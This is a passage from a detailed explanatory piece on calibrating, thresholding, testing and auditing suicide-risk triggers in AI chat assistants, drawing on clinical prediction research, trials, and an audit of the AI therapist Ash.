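Poor calibration can matter more than a small difference in AUC. Van Calster and colleagues describe a comparison of two models of heart disease risk in two million British patients. The models had almost identical AUCs, 0.771 and 0.776, but the second overestimated risk, so at the usual 20% threshold it selected 206 of every 1,000 men for treatment, compared with 110 for the first.

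### From harms to a threshold

Once each score has a probability, the threshold depends on how much harm a false alarm does and how much good a correct flag does. Let p be the probability of a true case, H the harm of a false alarm and B the benefit of a correct flag. The expected benefit of intervening is p × B, and the expected harm is (1 − p) × H. Intervening is worthwhile when the benefit is at least as large as the harm, which happens when

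p ≥ H / (H + B)

Suppose a needless banner does one-fiftieth as much harm as a useful one does good. The threshold probability is then 1 / 51, or about 2%. A score of 1 corresponds to a probability of 0.8% and a score of 2 to 5.1%, so the banner should appear at scores of 2 or higher. If a mistaken message to a relative does as much harm as a correct one does good, the threshold for sending it is 50%, so the message should go out at scores of 4 or higher. For simplicity, both interventions have the same target. A provider that sends messages only about stated plans would need a separate table of rates for plans.

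| Threshold | Flagged | True cases flagged | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 960 | 4.8% | 96% |
| 2 | 6,000 | 850 | 14% | 85% |
| 3 | 1,500 | 620 | 41% | 62% |
| 4 | 400 | 290 | 73% | 29% |
| 5 | 100 | 90 | 90% | 9% |

A score justifies showing the banner only if the risk at that score reaches the threshold probability. Showing the banner from a score of 1 gives a PPV of 4.8%, which is above 2% only because the higher scores raise the average. Including the conversations that score exactly 1 would add 126 false alarms for each extra true case, and the provider had decided to accept at most 50.

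Even with the right threshold, 110 of the 400 messages are mistakes, and 710 true cases lead to no message. No other threshold would do better at this harm ratio. If the provider finds those results unacceptable, it needs better evidence.

B is the benefit of intervening, which is usually much smaller than the harm of the condition itself. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) illustrate this with ovarian tumours in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*. They put the harm of a missed cancer at 95 and the harm of a detected one at 15, since some patients die or become seriously ill even after detection. The benefit of detection is therefore 80. The harm of unnecessary surgery is 5, so the threshold is 5 / (5 + 80), or about 6%. Similarly, the banner adds less if the assistant's reply already includes a helpline number. If that changed the banner's ratio of harm to benefit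 from 1:50 to 1:10, the threshold would rise to 9%, and the banner should start appearing at a score of 3.

Many researchers use software to set the cut-off, for example by minimising total errors. For this table, that method would set the cut-off at 4 for every intervention, because it counts a needless banner and a missed one equally. At that cut-off, the banner would miss 71% of true cases. Wynants and colleagues point out that a cut-off set this way can also change by chance from one sample to the next.

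### Why a cut-off can't be copied

The general-purpose assistant uses the same five items, and we can assume each score has the same likelihood ratio as before. Bayes's rule then gives new probabilities for the lower base rate.

| Score | Likelihood ratio | Probability at a 1% base rate | Probability at a 0.15% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05% | 0.007% |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.8% | 0.1% |
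| 2 | 5.3 | 5.1% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 42 | 30% | 6.0% |
| 4 | 198 | 67% | 23% |
| 5 | 891 | 90% | 57% |

The threshold probabilities are still 2% and 50%, because the harms haven't changed. But the banner should now start at a score of 3 and the message at a score of 5. If the provider kept the old cut-off of 4, about 44 messages would be correct and 111 mistaken in every 100,000 conversations. With the new cut-off, about 14 would be correct and 10 mistaken. That is an improvement, although the messages would reach only 9% of true cases.

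If a company or research paper reports that "a score of 4 or more is high risk", another provider can't adopt that cut-off without knowing the base rate and the intervention it was based on. If the provider agrees with the harm ratio, it could use that ratio to work out its own cut-off.

### Net benefit and decision curves

Net benefit puts correct flags and false alarms on one scale, so that a provider can compare thresholds or entirely different triggers. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, describe it as similar to profit, with true cases found as income and false alarms as spending. The harm ratio acts as the exchange rate:

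net benefit = correct flags − false alarms × (H / B)

They divide the result by the number of people, but here it is easier to leave it as a count per 100,000 conversations.

| Threshold | Banner, ratio 1:50 | Message, ratio 1:1 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervene for everyone | −980 | −98,000 |
| 1 | 579 | −18,080 |
| 2 | 747 | −4,300 |
| 3 | 602 | −260 |
| 4 | 288 | 180 |
| 5 | 90 | 80 |
| Never intervene | 0 | 0 |

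The best thresholds are again 2 and 4. A net benefit of 747 means the banner does as much good as one that reached 747 true cases and nobody else. Sending messages at scores of 3 and above would be worse than never sending any, even though 41% of those messages would go to true cases.

People often disagree about the harm ratio, so a decision curve plots net benefit over a range of threshold probabilities. It can also compare methods. Suppose a language model's overall verdict has 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity on the same conversations (these figures are also invented). The checklist uses its best cut-off in each row below.

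| Threshold probability | Harm ratio | Checklist | Overall verdict | Intervene for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1:99 | 798 | 780 | 0 |
| 2% | 1:49 | 745 | 760 | −1,020 |
| 10% | 1:9 | 522 | 580 | −10,000 |
| 20% | 1:4 | 400 | 305 | −23,750 |
| 50% | 1:1 | 180 | −1,180 | −98,000 |

The verdict is better for threshold probabilities between about 1.6% and 14%, and the checklist is better outside that range. In this example, a provider should use the verdict for the banner and the checklist for the message. The checklist is better at 50% because the provider can adjust its cut-off, whereas a verdict of 0 or 1 has only one setting. A language model that gave a calibrated probability might do best in every row.

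At a 2% threshold, the verdict's lead equals only 15 extra true cases per 100,000 conversations. Vickers and colleagues argue that any gain in net benefit is worth having in theory, but that the cost and trouble of running a model may outweigh a small one. Published comparisons often don't settle whether the gain is large enough. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of machine learning in heart surgery, found that researchers rarely report decision curves.

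### Who should set the harm ratio?

A ratio of 1:50 means accepting 50 needless banners for each one that helps. Wynants and colleagues note that doctors and patients tend to value outcomes differently, and that the patients' views matter more in the end. The provider should therefore ask users what ratio they would accept for a banner, including people who have been suicidal and people who saw a banner they didn't need. For a message to a relative, it should ask relatives as well.

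The provider can ask, "How many people would you show this to needlessly in order to reach one who needs it?" Wynants and colleagues suggest asking for the highest and lowest sensible answers instead of a single figure. Because there are only six possible scores, quite different answers can lead to the same cut-off. In the product with a 1% base rate, any answer from about 19 to 126 gives a banner cut-off of 2. For the message, someone who thinks a mistaken message does half as much harm as a correct one does good should choose a cut-off of 4, and so should someone who thinks it does nearly twice as much.

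Companies have so far described their preferences in words, as OpenAI did for its alerts to parents. Meta supports its own alerts by quoting Larry Magid, who runs the online safety organisation ConnectSafely and believes that teenagers have a right to privacy but that parents need to know about a risk of self-harm. These statements identify the harms on each side without weighing them. If a company announced that it would accept up to three mistaken alerts for each correct one, it would be committing to a threshold of 25%, and outsiders could check whether its alerts met it.

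Users could also choose the threshold themselves. When Martin names his sister as his contact, the app could ask whether to write to her whenever his conversation suggests a serious risk or only if he states a plan. His answer would change the threshold but not the probability assigned to his conversation, and he would be choosing in advance, while he is calm. For users who don't choose, the provider has to set the threshold, and it may be tempted to count protection from lawsuits as a benefit of sending an alert. It should keep its legal costs separate from the harms and benefits to users.

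### How accurate does suicide prediction need to be?

Ross, Zuromski and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, worked out thresholds for two real interventions. They simulated American adults with a primary care doctor. Those a prediction model rated as high risk had a short assessment and were then offered either a safety plan with follow-up phone calls, which cost $96 and cut suicide attempts by 17%, or cognitive behavioural therapy, which cost $1,088 and cut them by 53%. An intervention counted as cost-effective if it cost no more than $150,000 per year of healthy life gained.

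| Requirement | Phone calls | Therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity needed, at 95% specificity | 17% | 36% |
| PPV needed, for a suicide attempt | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| PPV needed, for death by suicide | 0.07% | 0.2% |

A PPV of 0.8% means about 125 false alarms for each correct flag. That can be enough to justify a few phone calls, because they cost so little and a suicide attempt is so serious. Three existing models had sensitivities of 26%, 33% and 48% at the same specificity, so all three met the requirement for phone calls, but only the model with 48% sensitivity met the requirement for therapy.

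The required PPV hardly depended on the base rate. When Ross and colleagues halved or doubled the suicide risk in the population, the PPV needed for phone calls stayed between 0.77% and 0.81%, while the required sensitivity ranged from 34% down to 8%. In the invented example, too, the threshold probabilities stayed fixed while the cut-offs moved. The required PPV depended much more on how effective the help was, doubling to 1.6% if the phone calls prevented half as many attempts.

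That matters because most of the evidence for these treatments comes from people who had gone to an emergency department, often after an attempt. The treatments may help less for people a computer picks out. Ross and colleagues also left out harms such as stigma because they had no data on them in primary care. They recommended pilot studies rather than a wide rollout.

An English model with a 1% threshold produced a similar result. According to *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, using the OxMIS tool to select people with severe mental illness for extra care would save money and slightly improve their health. Seyedsalehi and Fazel cite both results in their criticism of the English guidance, but both come from simulations.

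A points score can meet the standard that Ross and colleagues set for phone calls. *Development and validation of the Durham Risk Score* reports a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 86% for suicide attempts at a cut-off of 6. If those figures held in the simulated population, where 0.175% of people attempt suicide each year, the PPV would be about 1.0%. The paper also describes a cut-off of 9, which selects roughly the top 5% of scores, so the same score can serve two purposes with different cut-offs.

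For an assistant, these studies support offering help at low probabilities when the help works and a false alarm has minor consequences. A banner is cheaper than a phone call but probably does less good, so a provider can't just adopt the 0.8% threshold. The studies provide even less support for a low threshold for messages to relatives, because Ross and colleagues didn't count any harm like a sister learning something that Martin wanted to keep private.

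### When reviewers' time sets the threshold

If a needless human review does one-tenth as much harm as a useful one does good, the threshold probability is 9%. In the product with a 1% base rate, reviewers should then read every conversation that scores 3 or more, which is 1,500 in every 100,000. If they have time for only 400, the cut-off has to rise to 4. They then miss the 330 true cases that score 3, and net benefit falls from 532 to 279.

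Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, show how to calculate the net benefit that remains when resources are limited, before a model goes into use. They call this the realised net benefit. In one of their examples, an intensive care unit has only three free beds. The unit can recover some of the lost benefit by converting surgical beds for the very sickest patients, but this makes each false alarm worse. A provider could similarly call in extra clinicians only for scores of 5 and stated plans.

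Additive scores are awkward here because they produce many ties. If the reviewers have time for 1,000 conversations, they can read the 400 that score 4 or 5 and then 600 of the 1,100 that score 3. Choosing those 600 at random would find about 180 of the 330 true cases among the conversations that score 3. Learned weights could rank the tied conversations better, even if the provider keeps unit weights for the banner.

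Reviewer capacity also has to match the busiest hour. With a one-hour target like OpenAI's, a team that can handle the daily average may still fall behind at midnight. If traffic doubles and the team doesn't grow, the threshold has to rise even though no user's risk has changed. The provider should therefore calculate the threshold from the harms first, then record how many true cases go unread because of staffing. Otherwise people can mistake a threshold raised for lack of reviewers for a clinical judgment.

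Lowering the threshold can also wear reviewers down. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* warns of "alarm fatigue" when most alerts are false. The threshold formula counts every false alarm as equally harmful, but a reviewer who has seen a hundred in a shift may be less careful with the next true case. Showing a banner doesn't require a reviewer, so alarm fatigue is a reason to set a higher threshold for human review than for the banner.

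### When recalibration is enough

Recalibration changes the probability attached to each score but not the items or their points, so whether it is enough depends on what has gone wrong.

| Sign of miscalibration | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too many or too few true cases overall, slope near 1 | A different base rate | Shift all the log odds by the same amount |
| Slope well below 1 | Weights that copied chance patterns, or less reliable item marks | Re-estimate the intercept and slope, and check the marks |
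| Average and slope right, but points off the diagonal | A logistic fit that doesn't suit the score | Use the observed rate at each score |
| Right overall, wrong for one language or age group | Items that mean different things in different groups | Rewrite the items, or calibrate each group separately |
| Rates that barely rise with the score | Items that don't distinguish true cases | Build a new score |

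The general-purpose assistant needs only the first remedy. Subtracting 1.91 from the log odds (multiplying the odds by about 0.15) corrects every probability in the old table. The provider then has to look up its cut-offs again in the corrected table.

Populations seldom differ only in their base rate. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for blocked heart arteries, developed on patients of whom 31% had the condition and then tested in Innsbruck, where 44% had it. Adjusting only for the base rate would have raised the predictions, but they were already too high (intercept −1.04) and too extreme (slope 0.63). Re-estimating all the model's weights improved its calibration, but that requires a fairly large new sample. Suicide models can have the same problem. In *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*, Walsh, Johnson and colleagues (2021)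 followed 77,973 patients and found that their model performed differently across clinical settings, so it needed recalibration and updating before use in a new one.

Recalibration cannot fix a score that ranks people badly. The English hospitals could have calibrated SAD PERSONS on average by assigning a 30% chance of another episode to the patients it flagged and 28% to everyone else, but staff would have learned almost nothing from the difference.

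## Testing the trigger before relying on it

A provider that has just set its thresholds knows only that the trigger works on the conversations it used to set them. It still has to find out whether the trigger works on other conversations and whether the people it flags end up any better off. It makes sense to start with the test that needs the fewest resources, because a trigger that fails it doesn't need a more demanding one.

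| Test | What the provider does | What a failure might look like |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on labels | Two people label the same conversations without seeing the score or each other's labels | One counts Martin as a true case and the other doesn't |
| Held-out cases | Scores users who played no part in building the trigger | The classifier does well on Ruth's second recipe chat only because it learned from her first |
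| Later period | Fixes the items, prompts, model version and thresholds, then scores a later month | Users have adopted a new word for suicide |
| Other languages and products | Repeats the tests with native speakers as reviewers | A translated isolation item picks out everyone who lives alone |
| Effect on users | Randomly assigns flagged users to different interventions | People see the banner and do nothing |

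Between the accuracy tests and the trial, the provider can run the trigger silently, so that it scores live conversations without starting any intervention. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) describes a silent run of a hospital model before any clinician saw an alert. The assistant's existing safeguards have to stay on during a silent run because some of the people being scored will be in danger.

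### How a test can flatter the trigger

A test sample with too many true cases inflates the PPV, as with Verily's half-and-half test set. On Koko, an app where mostly young users post about their problems and help each other, a classifier looks for posts that suggest a crisis. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) reported that the classifier had a PPV of 90% on more than 10,000 labelled posts. With its sensitivity of 64% and specificity of 98%, it would reach that PPV only if roughly a sixth to a fifth of the test posts were crises.

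The system flagged 5.4% of the people who posted on the live app. If its error rates were the same as in the test, about 5.5% of the people who posted were true cases and the PPV was about 65%. Of the flagged users, 65.5% agreed that they were in a crisis. The close match is partly luck, because the test's specificity of 98% is rounded, and the PPV would be 58% if the exact figure were 97.6% and 72% if it were 98.4%. Some users may also have denied a real crisis, since 41% of those who said the classifier was wrong and later answered a survey reported using a crisis service. The same classifier would have had a PPV of 97% on a sample in which half the people were true cases.

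A test with too many obvious cases overstates a trigger's sensitivity. Suppose a trigger catches 98% of users who state the danger outright and 40% of those who only hint at it. If 91% of the true cases in the test are explicit, as in Verily's test set, the measured sensitivity is 93%. The trigger's sensitivity in the product would be only 69% if half of the true cases there are explicit.

This may be why two recent accounts of chatbots differ so much. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 chatbots in 2,550 scripted conversations. Every script opened with a plain statement, ranging from a wish to be dead to an intention to act that day, and the chatbot recommended outside help in every conversation. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), published the same month, reported on research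 in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help.

Synthetic users cause a related problem because they are more consistent than people. When Nepal and colleagues' scripted user turns down a referral, he writes "I don't want to talk to anyone else", whereas Martin might write "maybe, can we just finish the email". The script also continues whatever the chatbot replies, so it can't show whether an intervention would lead a real user to close the app.

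Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.1 gave very different results depending on the method. The model responded appropriately to 97.2% of synthetic single messages with a clear risk, but in only 56% of longer synthetic conversations. When Anthropic asked it to continue real conversations, some of which older models had handled badly, it responded appropriately in 36%. That last test was deliberately hard, so we can't attribute the whole drop to real users being messier.

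Tuning the threshold on the test set can make a poor trigger look perfect. Suppose a provider has 100 non-cases and sets the threshold just above the highest-scoring one. The measured specificity is 100%. But a new non-case has a 1 in 101 chance of scoring higher than all of those 100, so the provider should expect a specificity of about 99%. At a base rate of 0.15% and a sensitivity of 80%, that reduces the PPV from an apparent 100% to about 11%. Trying twenty prompts and reporting the best one causes the same problem more gradually. Choosing the threshold and prompt on one set of conversations and reporting results from another avoids this.

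If a similar model labels the test cases, the test won't reveal mistakes that it shares with the trigger. For example, the labelling model might recognise 80 of 100 true cases. The trigger might then catch 76 of those 80 but only 2 of the other 20, because both models tend to miss the same indirect wording. Its measured sensitivity would be 95% (76 of 80), but its true sensitivity would be 78% (78 of 100).

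Nepal and colleagues partly avoided this. They used a judge from Mistral for their main measure, and none of the chatbots they tested were Mistral's. They used Grok 4.3 to code the content of the replies, although Grok 4.7 was one of the 17 chatbots, and one person checked 100 of its codings. A provider that uses model labels should have people check a random sample of the conversations the models agree on, as well as those they disagree on, because any mistakes the models share will be in conversations they agree on.

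### Simple methods on the same cases

A sensitivity of 74% is hard to judge until we know what a much simpler method would have achieved, because elaborate methods have sometimes added nothing. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, which used health records from about 25 million visits, reports that more complex models did not improve suicide prediction.

A provider should therefore compare its trigger with at least four methods: a single strong item, a score with unit weights, a score with learned weights, and a language model's overall verdict. In this invented test, all four methods use the same 200 true cases, and each method's threshold was set on earlier data to flag about 2% of non-cases.

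| Method | True cases caught, of 200 | Sensitivity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One item: thoughts of ending one's life | 124 | 62% | 55% to 68% |
| Five items, unit weights | 116 | 58% | 51% to 65% |
| Five items, learned weights | 136 | 68% | 61% to 74% |
| Overall verdict | 148 | 74% | 68% to 80% |

Here the unit-weighted score is no better than its best item, so the provider would have no reason to add up the other four.

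The intervals for learned weights and the overall verdict overlap, but that doesn't settle whether the verdict is better. Both methods scored the same people, so the comparison depends on how often they disagreed. If the verdict caught 20 cases that learned weights missed, and missed 8 that they caught, its lead is 6 percentage points, with an interval of about 1 to 11. If those counts were 40 and 28, the lead would still be 6 points, but the interval would run from about −2 to 14. Readers can't distinguish between these situations if a provider publishes only the table.

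Another baseline is to ask the user directly about suicidal thoughts. Old transcripts can't be used to test this because nobody asked the question, so the provider would have to recruit users who agree to answer it, then score their conversations with the other methods. It would also need a separate source for the labels, such as an interview with a clinician, because the user's answer is one of the methods being tested.

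Hospitals already have a baseline of this kind in item 9 of the PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire, which asks how often the patient has had thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm. According to *Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* (Stumbo, Hooker and colleagues, 2025), models built from the records of about 20 million visits had AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 and predicted suicidal behaviour better than that question did. This is a point in favour of learned weights, although the models had years of medical history, which a chat company does not have.

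### Whom does the trigger miss?

A trigger can work well on average but barely work for one group. Yates Coley and colleagues tested for this in 2021 in two models that predict suicide within 90 days of a mental health visit, using data from nearly 14 million visits to seven American health systems. According to Kaiser Permanente's *Study examines racial inequity in suicide prediction models* (2021), the 5% of visits that one model flagged as riskiest accounted for nearly half of the suicides among white patients, but only about 7% of those among Black, American Indian and Alaska Native patients.

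Changing the threshold wouldn't have fixed this, because the models also ranked patients much less accurately in some groups. One model had an AUC of 0.83 for white patients and 0.60 for American Indian and Alaska Native patients. Coley's team suggested that the records of American Indian and Alaska Native patients contain fewer warning signs because these patients have less access to mental health care and clinicians are less likely to diagnose them when they do get care. Officials may also record some of their suicides as accidents, which would make the labels wrong too.

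Such gaps aren't inevitable. Kaiser Permanente found no racial or ethnic disparities when it audited a different model, which it uses in Washington State to predict suicide attempts. *Predicting suicide death after emergency department visits* also reports similar performance across racial and ethnic groups. Because results vary between models, a provider has to test its own trigger for gaps.

Small numbers make it difficult to measure how well a trigger works in each group. In one of the settings in *Evaluating model generalizability for suicide attempt risk prediction*, only one Black patient had attempted suicide, so the measured sensitivity for Black patients could only be 0% or 100%. If a trigger catches 8 of 10 true cases in a group, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from about 49% to 94%. With 80 of 100, it runs from 71% to 87%. A provider may have to search for more true cases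 in its smaller groups, and until it has them, it should report that it doesn't know how well the trigger works for those users.

An equal threshold ensures that two people with the same score get the same response, but they may not be equally likely to be true cases. Suppose a trigger has 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity in two groups, with base rates of 1% and 0.2%. Its flags are right 29% of the time in the first group and 7% in the second. If the provider instead calibrates the score within each group and acts at the same probability, a person at the threshold has the same chance of being a true case in both groups, but sensitivity will usually differ. When base rates differ, no imperfect trigger can have the same sensitivity, specificity and PPV in every group.

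Which of these the provider should try to equalise depends on the intervention. Given the harms of each intervention, similar sensitivity seems most important for a banner, and an equal probability seems most important for a message to a relative.

 

Setting separate thresholds by race would also require the provider to know or guess each user's race, which few users would welcome. Setting them by language would be easier, because the trigger already processes the user's text.

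### Slang, dialect and fiction

With an additive score, gaps between groups often start when the model marks the items. A model might mark "that's me away" as a final goodbye when a Scottish user is only leaving the chat. It might also take a teenager literally when she writes that an exam killed her, and think she is in danger. New slang and fiction can mislead it too.

Adding up the marks can widen a gap between groups. Under the marking errors assumed earlier, where the model detects 90% of the items that are present, someone with three true items reaches the threshold of 3 about 75% of the time. If the model detects only 70% of them in a particular dialect, that figure falls to 39%, so a gap of 20 percentage points in detection becomes a gap of 36 points in how often the banner appears.

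The provider can test whether dialect affects the marking by asking speakers of a dialect to rewrite labelled messages in their own words without changing the meaning. If the marks change, the marking is at fault, and changing the weights or the threshold would not properly fix it. The provider can also test how fiction is marked by putting the same sentence in a story and in a message about the user's own life, where the marks should differ.

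### What the reporting guidelines would ask

Two guidelines for medical prediction models cover much of this ground. TRIPOD+AI, which Gary Collins and colleagues published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist of what a study should report. PROBAST+AI, which Karel Moons and colleagues published in 2025, helps readers judge a model's quality and the risk of bias in its tests. It has four areas, which translate fairly easily to a wellbeing trigger:

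| Area | Questions for a wellbeing trigger |
|---|---|
| Participants and data | Do the test conversations resemble those in the product, including people who are miserable but safe? |
| Predictors | Did the model mark the items using only the messages available when the trigger would have run? |
| Outcome | Did reviewers apply one written definition without seeing the score? |
| Analysis | Were there enough true cases, and did the provider check calibration on new conversations? |

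The question about predictors is easy to overlook. Suppose Ruth states her plan in message 12 of a 40-message conversation. If the test scores the whole conversation, later remarks may help the trigger flag her, but in the product it would have had to fire based on only the first 12 messages.

Under TRIPOD+AI, the provider would also be expected to describe where the conversations came from, how it addressed fairness, whether it involved the people affected, and how others can obtain the model or its predictions. For an overall verdict, this last item would presumably mean publishing the prompt and the model version. A provider worried about evasion could keep the exact items private and still publish its sample sizes, error rates and results by group.

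### Does the intervention help?

A trigger can pass all of these tests and still help nobody. The Koko study also included a randomised trial, which assigned 39,450 new users to one of two versions of the app. Of these users, 1,580 later wrote a post that the system flagged. All of them saw a list of crisis services. In one version, the app also asked how likely they were to use the services, and anyone who didn't answer "very likely" could read short replies to common worries. Someone afraid that a helpline would call the police, for example, learned that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases.

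Several hours later, the app asked whether they had tried any of the services, and 41% answered. Of those, 48.9% in the version with the extra help said yes, compared with 39.8% in the other. If nobody else used a service, the rates are 20.5% and 16.1%, so the app had to offer the extra help to about 23 people for one more to use a service.

The result is encouraging but narrow. It relies on what users reported, mostly within a day, and Jaroszewski and colleagues did not measure whether anyone was safer. One of them, Robert Morris, co-founded Koko. Since both groups saw the helplines, the trial also can't show whether listing helplines is better than showing nothing. It is stronger evidence for adding a question to Martin's banner than for the banner itself.

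Chatbots seldom do what worked on Koko. Koko users' most common reason for not using a service was that they just wanted to chat, and the first refusal in Nepal and colleagues' script was similar: "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." Of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help after a refusal, only 2% asked what was holding the user back. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending help through an average of 9.94 of 10 refusals but rarely asked whether the user was safe. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped recommending help after the first refusal, though it asked about safety in every reply. In all five pairs of older and newer model versions, the newer version stopped after fewer refusals.

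Nobody knows which behaviour is best, and Nepal and colleagues call for experiments. They tested the models without the apps around them, so a Claude.ai user might still have seen a helpline banner after the model stopped mentioning helplines.

### Trials with clinicians

Walsh and colleagues' trial tested how to get clinicians to act on a flag. At neurology clinics in Tennessee, a model estimated each patient's risk of attempting suicide within 30 days. When the estimate was 2% or higher, the software randomly showed the clinician either a pop-up or a small icon in the patient's record. Clinicians chose to assess the patient in 42% of the 289 visits with a pop-up and 4% of the 307 visits with an icon.

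The pop-up's advantage was smaller in the clinicians' notes. They documented an assessment in 22% of visits with the pop-up, about half as often as they had said they would do one, and in 4% of visits with the icon. The rate had been 8% among similar patients a year earlier. So a flag that is easy to overlook may do no good, however accurate it is. A chat company's review queue needs to make flags hard to miss, and the company should count completed reviews instead of clicks.

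The trial couldn't show whether the alerts prevented suicide attempts, because the clinics' records contained none in either group during the following 30 days. The model's average predicted risk was about 3.3%, which implies that about 19 of the 561 patients would attempt suicide. The records may have missed some attempts that were treated elsewhere, and a few assessments may have helped, but the model probably overestimated the risk in these clinics.

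Stumbo and colleagues' trial is meant to measure suicide attempts within 90 and 180 days of a visit. It takes place in three American health systems, which have 53 behavioural health clinics between them. In its stepped-wedge design, every clinic begins without the model, and groups of clinics start using it at different times, in random order. The researchers can then compare clinics that have switched with those still waiting, and each clinic with its own past. They will also check how many patients the model flags whom item 9 of the PHQ-9 would have missed. Seyedsalehi and Fazel described the trial as still under way in early 2026.

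A chat company could copy this design by launching a new banner in a few countries at a time, in random order. Unlike a health system, it has no records of suicide attempts, so it would have to settle for measuring outcomes such as contact with a helpline.

### Do banners bring people to help or drive them away?

No one appears to have published a randomised trial of an AI assistant's crisis banner. There is little evidence even on messages to people whose online activity suggests they are at risk. Only three of the 24 studies in *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a 2026 review, examine such messages.

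The nearest large survey, *Experiences of Social Media Platforms' Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content*, is about social media. It found that 34% of respondents had contacted one of the professional services that platforms suggest, but 53% felt these services weren't relevant to them. About 80% said they would be more likely to accept help by text message than by calling a helpline. The survey had no comparison group, so we can't tell how many would have contacted a service without the suggestion. Still, a provider could easily put a text service at the top of its banner and test whether more people use it.

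Interventions may also put some people off. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) collected accounts from 53 people who had turned to an AI in a mental health crisis. Many had done so because they couldn't reach a professional or feared burdening someone, and some were frustrated when the AI kept referring them to helplines. The researchers recruited them through a mental health charity's website and newsletter, so people who had given up seeking help were probably less likely to take part.

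The reply that accompanies the banner matters too. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) found that one open model, OLMo-2-32b, became less likely to invite further conversation as users showed more signs of risk. A user who gets a phone number and a reply that closes the subject may feel dismissed, even if the banner was triggered correctly.

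A large provider could answer the main question quickly. Suppose 5% of people who see the current banner contact a helpline, and a new version would raise that to 6%. A trial would need about 8,200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. ChatGPT probably has enough users at risk to fill both groups within a week. Both groups could get a helpline number, as they did on Koko, so the trial wouldn't have to withhold help from anyone.

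The provider should also record how many people in each group stop using the assistant, but that number is hard to interpret alone. Martin might not come back because the banner embarrassed him, or because he closed the app and rang his sister. The provider could find out only by asking a follow-up question, and the people who left are the least likely to answer it.

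## Auditing a trigger in use

Once a trigger is live, missed cases are harder to find than false alarms. A user who gets a banner he doesn't need can close it and perhaps complain, but when a user who needs help gets nothing, nobody at the company finds out unless someone reads the conversation. Auditors therefore have to look for missed cases among the conversations that didn't set off the trigger, which takes more reading than most people would expect.

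*Beyond Simulations*, a study of the AI therapist Ash, is probably the most detailed published attempt to audit a trigger in use. Four of its six researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, and a fifth received research funding from the company.

### Two safeguards and four votes

Ash has two safeguards. The model that writes the replies can recommend a crisis line, and a separate classifier reads the user's messages without seeing the replies. The classifier's first stage picks out any messages that might be relevant, and a slower language model then checks them. If that model confirms a risk, the app shows a banner and monitors the replies more closely for up to five turns.

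The researchers drew 20,000 random conversations, half from September 2025 and half from December, from users who had agreed to share their data for research. They ran a language-model judge on each conversation four times. Each run that found suicidal thoughts or self-harm counted as one vote, so the total is an additive score with unit weights. Because all four runs used the same model, a high total mostly shows that the judge is consistent. In September, 231 conversations got one vote, 87 got two, and 258 got three or four.

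Psychologists then read the conversations that the judge had flagged and the classifier had not. In September, one vote was enough to send them a conversation, so they had 276 to read, and 231 of those were false alarms. The company couldn't sustain that workload, so it raised the threshold to three votes for December.

| | September | December | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
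| Votes needed | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 | |
| Flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Of these, caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Read by psychologists | 276 | 68 | 344 |
| Confirmed as true cases | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Confirmed, with no crisis resources | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The classifier missed 80 confirmed cases, but Ash gave crisis resources in 77 of them. The other three involved self-harm without confirmed suicidal thoughts. One user wrote an ambiguous "SH" just before the conversation ended. Another promised to contact someone but got no helpline number until two conversations later. In the third case, Ash calmed the user down without mentioning a helpline, though it had given one a week earlier and did so again three days later.

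All three had at least three votes, so the stricter threshold would have found them too. But changing the threshold makes the two months hard to compare, because some of September's 45 confirmed cases may have had only one or two votes, and the psychologists would not have seen such cases in December. A provider that has to raise its threshold during an audit should keep reading a small random sample of the conversations that no longer qualify.

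### Three failures out of how many?

The study's headline failure rate is 0.38%, or 3 of the 800 conversations that the judge flagged, but the psychologists found that 264 of those were false alarms. Without them, the rate is 3 out of 536, or 0.56%. The psychologists didn't check the 456 conversations that the classifier caught, so the rate would be higher still if any of those were false alarms too.

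The methods section defines the main measure differently, as a share of the cases that clinicians confirmed. That gives 3 out of 80, or 3.8%, with a 95% interval of about 1% to 11%. This is the rate at which Ash's replies failed to make up for a miss by the classifier, and it's ten times the headline figure.

By the same counts, the classifier missed at least 15% of the true cases that the judge flagged (80 of 536). The share would be higher if some of the 456 were false alarms. One user had invented a code of shapes and colours for self-harm and for how strong the urge was. Later messages that used only the code didn't trigger the classifier, but the reply model recognised the code and gave crisis resources. A provider with a similar design should therefore repeat its audit when it changes the reply model, even if the trigger stays the same, because a worse reply model would make each missed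 case more dangerous.

### What six true cases can show

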